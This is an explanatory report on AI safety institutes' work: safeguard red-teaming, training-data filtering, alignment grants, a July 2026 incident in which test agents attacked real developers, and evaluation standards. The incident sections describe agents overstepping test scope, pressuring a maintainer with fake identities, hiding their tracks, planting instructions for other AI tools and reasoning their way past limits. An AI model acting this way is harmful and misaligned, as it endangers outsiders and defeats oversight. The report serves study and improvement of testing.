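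Blocking only the attack that testers used may leave close variants working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that after one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A good retest should therefore include the original attack, variations on it, and a sample of harmless requests to check whether the fix has made the model refuse too much. Anthropic gave both governments' testers successive versions of its classifiers and found that long collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests.

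*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) counts dozens of weaknesses found during AISI's biosecurity work with the two companies, and NIST pointed to the companies' accounts as evidence of concrete improvements. Everyone making these claims took part in the work and has a reason to present it well. The repairs seem real, since the companies gain little by inventing flaws in their own products. It is less certain how much harder the repairs made an attack, because neither company published how much effort an attack took before and after.

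AISI also cannot retest a repaired safeguard on a model it cannot access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model.

Once a product is public, many more people can look for weaknesses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, and AISI have backed schemes that pay outsiders to report these weaknesses privately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Software companies have run such schemes for years. Anthropic finds that the public sends in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

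### Safeguards for open-weight models

Developers cannot repair a model once people have downloaded its weights, so they have to do most of the safety work before release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* singles out two measures. One is a full-access audit, in which testers deliberately modify the model to learn how dangerous someone else could make it. The other is filtering the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. Developers can also release a model in stages, watching how people use it before publishing the weights, or decide not to publish them.

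*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested filtering dangerous information out of language models' training data. AISI reported that filtering could resist harmful retraining more than ten times as well as protections added after training. But models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

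In October 2026 AISI published a test of the same idea on protein language models. These learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use them to design medicines, but a model trained on viral proteins could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data with the viral proteins removed.

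The researchers then compared the models on three tasks. In one, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and were scored on how closely the ranking matched laboratory results (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. The same increase in size added only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. Filtering had therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the gain on viral proteins, while the gains on other proteins were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

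Filtering reduced performance mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had performed best. For several other families, including the one that contains influenza, the mutation scores barely changed. A developer that checked only the average score after filtering its data could wrongly conclude that filtering had worked for those families too.

The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size. If it kept rising as it did between the models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters, undoing the filtering in a model ten times larger than the largest one tested would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,700. This projection is crude, but it suggests that size alone will not make filtering secure any time soon.

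Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used one design, and measured the models' skill with viral proteins rather than their ability to cause harm. Their figure leaves out the cost of finding the data, most of which is public, and some attackers would not know how to retrain a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so lack of expertise may be becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter attackers without stopping them.

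Models that had not seen a viral family mostly failed to pick up its patterns from other families, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could work better than filtering alone, though only for data that is not already public. A developer could also put the model behind an access check. AISI has begun testing whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, because an access check gives little protection if an agent can rebuild the model.

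### Paying for research

Filters and refusals are designed to stop people from misusing a model. They do much less to stop a model from pursuing aims its developer never intended, and no existing method reliably prevents that. AISI therefore uses the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, to fund outside researchers looking for such a method.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first awards in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams from 42 countries had applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals.

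Three of the projects show how widely AISI has spread its bets:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. They are studying, among other things, whether making a system forget some of what it has seen could improve its behaviour.
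- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict mathematically, which might let developers steer a model away from bad solutions.

AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the average grant pays for about four and a half years of one person's work. Grantees can also get computing credits and advice from AISI's alignment team. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a university can more easily cover a month's wages before being paid than a small independent team can.

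The awards are less than a year old, and AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no findings from them. That is normal for basic research, but AI companies release new models much faster than most academics finish a project. Continuity is also a problem. In February AISI said applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

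A separate programme, the systemic safety grants, pays for research on making society better able to withstand AI's harms. AISI offered up to £200,000 per project in October 2024 and named 20 recipients the following April, so the awards total at most £4 million. These projects have had longer to produce results than those funded by the alignment grants, but the same publications list includes no results from them either.

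### Helping defenders

Safeguards on the leading models buy time, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", but the time reduces harm only if defenders use it.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, identifies three jobs that AI could speed up: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and responding to them. The British government tried using AI for the first of these on its own software in mid-2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used leading models to search published government code for flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC.

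They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run programs on government machines. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The price leaves out staff time, which probably cost far more. Models found possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and some departments already knew about some of the findings and had protections in place. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". A hospital with one overworked technician would gain little from a list of 400 flaws unless someone also helped to rank and repair them.

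Repairing a flaw gives protection whichever model the attacker uses. The centre plans a second phase that will cover more departments and include unpublished government code.

### Who should pay

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the products that AISI's experts helped to secure. They could hire more red-teamers themselves, and a taxpayer might reasonably ask why a public body is improving a private company's product for free. This work could also weaken AISI's independence, since testers who spent months strengthening a safeguard may hesitate to call it inadequate.

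AISI writes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant both to help developers and to teach the government what the risks are. Testers who have attacked several companies' safeguards can tell ministers how well each kind holds up, which no single company could do. They can also draw on the government's secret intelligence. Most victims of an attack would be people who never bought the product, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

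This reply is convincing for tests that need secret knowledge or a comparison across companies. It is weaker for routine retests of a filter, which a competent private firm could do. Medicines regulators charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and a government could likewise charge AI developers for routine retests. The fees could go into a central fund so that no tester depends on one company. If the scheme is voluntary, however, developers can easily avoid the fees by no longer submitting models.

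## Running dangerous tests safely

To find out the most harm a model can do, a safety body has to run it without its usual safeguards, give it hacking tools and tell it to attack something. The test environment is then the only thing keeping the model away from other people's computers, and a gap in it can turn a test into a real attack. AISI found such a gap in July 2026, after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

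### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that began as a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. Staff had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. Both settings were standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time.

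In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test and used invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools.

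On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub, where the project's developers share their work. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

The response was quick, but the alert came late. The activity had started on 25 July, and Willison (2026) reproduced on his software blog a timeline of the worst run that covers 34.5 hours. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Its general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

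The attacks failed mostly because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. AISI found no real-world harm and no attempt to break out of its own sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the agents ran, but it acknowledged several near misses. In March, AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape their sandboxes, but in July the agents had no need to escape because staff had deliberately given them the connection.

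AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

### How much the numbers show

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or 3 per cent, with an interval of about 0.5 to 15 per cent. If the two models were equally likely to go out of scope, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

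The other five models took no unsanctioned action in the remaining 44 runs. That is about nine runs per model, which is too few to rule out a rate as high as 28 per cent.

All these calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some were not. Later agents found and used accounts and materials that earlier ones had left online, so once one agent had gone out of scope, the next could do so more easily. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its GitHub login details for other agents on the same test, and later left written instructions for coordinating their work.

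The true intervals are therefore wider. Statisticians often handle this by working out how many independent runs would carry the same information. If runs influence one another in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *n* runs are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of five and a *ρ* of 0.5, both invented, the 43 Mythos 5 runs would be worth about 14. Three out-of-scope runs in 14 give the same rate of 21 per cent, but an interval of about 8 to 48 per cent. Even that range applies only to these two ranges with these settings, and says little about how often Mythos 5 would do the same in ordinary use.

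### Why the agents went out of scope

According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's technical report listed five possible contributing factors, several of which concern choices or mistakes by AISI's own staff.

One cause was a misconfigured prompt, which in some runs led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. An agent that sees no legitimate solution but keeps working is likely to try an illegitimate one. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

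Without the open connection, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing classifiers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions involved. But agents stayed in scope in more than 90% of runs, so the set-up alone does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

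AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its staff later tested how much this mattered. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reconstructed the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while a simulator supplied the results of its actions.

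With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 trials. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three. AISI finds those three concerning, and they are a good reason not to rely on instructions. But the drop also suggests that a plain prohibition could have prevented much of what happened in July.

The same experiment is strong evidence about the model's disposition. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is just as common among human developers. Every clearly invalid argument the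 researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they lacked the training data to check.

To find out how widespread the problem was, the researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that named a permitted target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The set-up can hardly explain differences this large, because the models faced the same scenarios. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether they were better behaved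 or better at recognising a test.

Anthropic reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after studying four incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a cyber evaluation that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic had at first described three of these cases as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

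In Anthropic's replication, the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, far above the 1 per cent or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that even the newer models go out of scope when they cannot succeed otherwise.

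AISI and Anthropic each have an interest in blaming the other, but both admitted faults on their own side, which makes their accounts more credible. Anthropic's model, Mythos 5, was unusually willing to attack outsiders, and AISI's test settings gave it the opportunity. A safety body cannot retrain the models it tests, so it has to change the test settings.

### A safer procedure

The steps below apply these lessons to the hospital range described earlier.

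1. **Justify internet access.** AISI now treats internet access as something staff must actively justify. An agent attacking a simulated hospital needs software tools, and staff can put copies of them inside the range beforehand. They should review the decision for each new generation of models. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.
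2. **Check that the task is solvable.** Someone should complete the range by the intended route, starting from exactly the prompt and files the agent will receive.
3. **State the limits.** The prompt should name the permitted machines and forbid contact with anyone else. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.
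4. **Restrict the network.** The range should block every connection that staff have not approved. The Australian guidance also recommends limited permissions and short-lived login credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Rebuilding the range after each run stops one agent from leaving anything there for the next.
5. **Monitor live.** A monitor should be able to stop a forbidden action before it takes effect.
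6. **Plan the response.** A named person on duty needs the authority to end the test, and staff should rehearse the shutdown. NIST's general guidance on incident response, revised in April 2025, treats readiness as part of everyday risk management: an organisation should already have assigned responsibilities, listed its systems and protected them before anything goes wrong.
7. **Notify those affected.** Staff should have contacts ready at the main software platforms and at the model's developer, and should preserve the logs so that they can tell each victim what the agent did.

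Live monitoring is probably the hardest of these to do well. If 122 runs each involve 1,000 actions, a monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 will raise about 122 false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them. What the monitor reads also matters. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A connection to an unapproved address is a violation whatever the model's reasoning, so the simplest alarms should depend on network traffic alone.

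Searching old logs is an unreliable way to find incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed closer review. AISI promised in August to audit its past evaluations too.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC. It called this a first phase and said AISI could now resume most of its evaluation work.

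### Realistic tests and contained ones

Containment can make a test less realistic, because real attackers search the web, download new tools and rent servers. A model that can do none of these things may perform worse in a test than it would for criminals, and ministers may underestimate the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, said more bluntly that "you just don't test without monitoring".

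Testers can keep much of the realism by giving the range its own copies of public websites and software libraries. Another option is a staff-run service that fetches pages for the agent but does not let it post, send messages or open accounts. Such a service would probably have stopped most of July's 19 actions, many of which required the agent to send something to an outsider. Data could still get out, because even a request for a page can carry it. Staff could measure how much the restrictions affect scores by running older, weaker models with and without them, although the newest models may use the web more.

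A simulator that invents every response is safer still. AISI used one for the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so nobody outside could be harmed. But a model may detect the simulation. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it received were fabricated, which makes it hard to know what the model would do on a real network.

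This problem affects behaviour tests most, and live access to strangers is also hardest to defend in these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real. OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, or about one case in 130, even though the work was real. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real could therefore do harm in ordinary use by mistaking real work for a simulation.

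### Who inspects the tester

AISI investigated its own incident, and the only other detailed analysis came from Anthropic, which developed the model responsible for most of the incident. In August, AISI said it planned for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. By 23 October, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access for the review.

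Anthropic has published more about the terms of METR's review of Anthropic's four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI should offer at least as much, because the most important evidence about what happened in July may be in its managers' earlier decisions. The agents' transcripts would not show why nobody had reconsidered the open connection.

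METR has the expertise, but it cannot compel AISI to answer questions or change anything. The NCSC understands secure networks and can handle secret material, but it helped to design the new arrangements and would be checking its own advice. Developers have leverage because they can suspend testing. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed it with new safeguards. The company now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run such models without cyber safeguards. These requirements also protect the public, but a company that can declare its examiner unsafe could use that power to avoid a test it doesn't want.

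Aviation offers a better model. Britain's air accident investigators belong to the transport ministry but work independently of the aviation regulator, and they aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. A small unit outside AISI's management could investigate serious testing incidents in the same way, with security clearance, access to staff and logs, and a duty to publish what it safely can. It could borrow technical experts from METR or another country's institute.

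Someone outside the evaluation team should also approve the riskiest tests in advance. If each test needed a separate three-day approval, a single approval would use up about a fifth of a 14-day access period. The approver could instead clear a range and its network settings once, and review them again only when staff change them or a new generation of models arrives.

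## Writing guidance and standards

The lessons from AISI's July 2026 incident make only AISI's own tests safer unless other testers adopt the same precautions. Safety bodies spread such lessons by publishing them. For example, NIST's list of CAISI's recent work includes key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. Nobody has to follow these practices, and the effect of such a document depends largely on whether a customer, court or legislature later gives it force.

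### Four kinds of document

Research findings are not binding. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that practitioners meet when they monitor AI systems after release. It mostly records gaps and open questions, although its NIST number, AI 800-4, makes it look like part of a set of rules.

Voluntary guidance recommends particular actions, but companies are not legally required to follow it. For example, NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives advice on how to choose, run and report automated tests.

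Committees of companies, governments and other experts write consensus technical standards, and they must broadly agree on the text. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses their risks. The standard is voluntary, but it consists of requirements, so an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them and issue a certificate. The certificate covers only how the company is managed, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

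Some codes and standards are tied to law. A company can decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it still has the duties in the AI Act that the Code explains. A European harmonised standard has more force than the Code because, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers.

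### How NIST produces guidance

NIST usually begins by gathering evidence. For AI 800-4, the American centre (then CAISI) started with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted what participants had said into categories. NIST's editorial board approved the text on 13 February 2026, and NIST published it in March. Participants had repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents, so these are possible topics for NIST's next guidance.

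AI 800-2 shows the later steps. NIST released a public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It asked readers which practices were missing or wrong, and which were too new to count as established. One reply was the privacy group EPIC's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. After a comment period, staff revise the text and issue either another draft or a final version, which organisations can adopt.

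In July 2026 the international network of safety bodies built its own guidance on the draft before there was a final version, and none seems to have appeared since. AI 800-1 has been in draft for longer and also seems to have no final version. The centre's first draft dates from July 2024, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025. A long-lived draft is awkward to write into a contract because the text could change.

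### What the AI 800 series asks for

AI 800-1 is for developers of models that people could misuse. It recommends that they work out in advance how someone might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, and protect the model's weights from theft. Before release, they should measure the risk and check that it is under control. After release, they should look for misuse, respond to it, and be open about how they manage the risk.

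AI 800-2 is for technical staff who test language models. Its practices fall into three groups: deciding what a test is for and choosing a benchmark that suits it, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A team that wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a hospital should therefore define that aim before it looks for a convenient set of tasks.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on similar questions. A buyer who reads that one model beat another needs to know which accuracy the tester meant, so NIST asks evaluators to specify this and to disclose their assumptions. The paper's method for estimating generalized accuracy often gives more precise results than a simple average, but only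 if its extra assumptions hold.

AI 800-4 makes no direct requests, but an organisation could turn its six categories of monitoring into a checklist. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to book operations could check whether the agent still does the job, whether it stays online, whether staff understand what it does, whether attackers can misuse it, whether it complies with the law, and whether patients are better off.

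The two documents that recommend practices to whole organisations or test teams are thus still drafts, while the finished ones are research reports.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act gives companies whose models carry systemic risk four broad duties, and the Code's safety chapter turns each into actions that the EU AI Office can check.

| Duty in the AI Act | Examples of what a signatory agrees to do |
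|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework, set measurable risk tiers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Run tests that are sound, relevant to real use and repeatable |
| Track and report serious incidents | Meet fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | State which attackers its security must withstand, including insiders |

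The rule on risk tiers is the most useful of these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the requirement that each risk have at least one tier the model has not reached. Suppose a company's top tier for hacking is "takes over a small, undefended network", and its newest model can do that. The company now has to describe something worse, such as taking over a network with active defenders, before it sees a model that can do it. Without this rule, a company's model could pass the highest threshold when the company has no plan for the next one.

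A company also has to organise itself to do this work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and drawn mostly from the Code, has headings for monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, reports on each model, and who inside the company is responsible for which risk.

When the duties took effect in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories, although their open-weight models are the hardest for a regulator to correct after release.

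Signing the Code gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies, but not immunity. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. The Commission also promised not to penalise signatories in the first year for failing to carry out every commitment immediately. That grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

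Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards under the Act since 2023 and missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their work mostly concerns "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force, so the Code remains the main way to show compliance.

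### The Network's first guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer grades. It does not cover safeguard tests, AI agents, uplift trials, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or the interpretation of results. Most of the dangerous-capability work that safety bodies do is therefore outside its scope.

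Within that scope, the advice to evaluators is to compare an automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and keep full logs. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This last check takes little effort and is meant to catch the sort of faulty set-up that made the first GLM-5.3 score from Japan's institute far too low.

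It is hard to write one tuning rule that suits every test. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's tasks to tune the set-up and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so this would leave only eight to twelve tasks for the result, too few to separate most models. NAAIMES says in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. For a small, expensive test, evaluators would do better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep nearly all of the test's own tasks for the result.

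The members had learned some of this by testing together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on AI agents and lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The aim was to find problems in the methods of testing agents, so the organisers did not name the models.

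Singapore's strand drew 158 tasks from public datasets and a new Kenyan set, then translated them from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Some tasks were open requests to do harm. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. In those cases, the agent failed if it either obeyed the hidden instructions or refused the innocent request. Counting these refusals as failures stops a useless agent from getting a perfect safety score.

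Two other models marked the results, and people checked those marks. The organisers measured how often the human and machine marks disagreed. But the people could see the machine's mark when they made their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. A safer design would have at least some people mark the same transcripts without seeing the machine's marks. One of the two marking models officially supported only English, so its marks in the other languages needed the human check most.

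The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the members will next work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. Agents are the more urgent subject because they were responsible for both AISI's incident and the break-in at Australia's Medicare website.

### AISI's advice to developers

AISI has begun to write for the companies that build models as well as for those who test them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, followed the British prime minister's promise at the United Nations to work towards standards for secure and transparent development. AISI argues that recent progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that dangers now emerge while a model is still in development. It wants to work out new practices and controls with companies and other governments.

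AISI says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, though the practices could later inform formal standards. It lacks the legal powers to impose requirements. A voluntary approach also has a practical advantage, because AISI needs companies to explain how they train models before it can advise them on how to do it.

At least one company had already started drafting guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks earlier, proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI has experience of such incidents that AISI lacks, but it also has an interest in a standard that its own procedures already meet. AISI should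 therefore test OpenAI's proposals against evidence from several developers before adopting them.

### How a document comes to lower risk

Guidance lowers risk only when it changes what somebody builds, buys or checks. The simplest way for a government to bring about such a change is to require its suppliers to follow the guidance. In spring 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the American government. It covers USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and compare AI tools. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* reports that CAISI will help with methods for measuring security and reliability, guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring it afterwards.

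The memorandum does not require agencies to reject a model that performs badly. To reduce risk, GSA would have to go further, for example by refusing to list a product until its supplier has passed a test for hidden malicious instructions. A developer that wants federal customers would then have a reason to fix the weakness, and it would probably sell the repaired version to everyone. This approach affects only products that governments want to buy, so it does nothing about a gang running GLM-5.3 on its own computers.

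Private contracts work in the same way on a smaller scale. A hospital could require the supplier of its booking agent to test the agent using a named method, keep logs and report any security incident within a day. Voluntary advice then becomes a promise the hospital can enforce. Large hospitals may be able to insist on such terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

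An insurer could charge less to companies that follow good guidance, or refuse to cover those that don't. To set a sensible discount, it needs to know how much a practice reduces claims, but AI is too new to have produced many claims. Insurance is therefore likely to matter more later than now.

Courts can use guidance even if nobody has agreed to follow it. In a negligence case, a judge or jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a published government recommendation is evidence of that. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners had fitted them. A developer that skipped a cheap, well-known test could face a similar argument. But a judgment comes years after the harm, and victims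 often cannot prove which model an attacker used.

Legislators also borrow from voluntary texts. In October 2023 the UK government asked companies to publish their safety policies, and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside the request. The first such policy had appeared the month before. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and METR counted 12 published policies by December 2025. By then California had passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Previously, they could have dropped their policies without breaking the law.

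*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require plans for risks from models that companies use internally. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so rules that began at public release would not have covered that period.

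The easiest way for a safety body to spread its standards is to have others copy its practices, and software is easier to copy than advice. AISI made Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, free to use in 2024. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then abandoned its own system, METR built its testing platform on it, and other government institutions have adopted it. People who use the toolkit get AISI's way of keeping logs and isolating agents without having to read a guideline. But a mistake in shared software can affect many evaluators at once, so some important results still need checking with a different tool.

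### Why guidance fails

Guidance often arrives late. NIST published a list of problems about 11 months after its first workshop on monitoring. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI models' time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about fivefold in 11 months. The EU Code appeared in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

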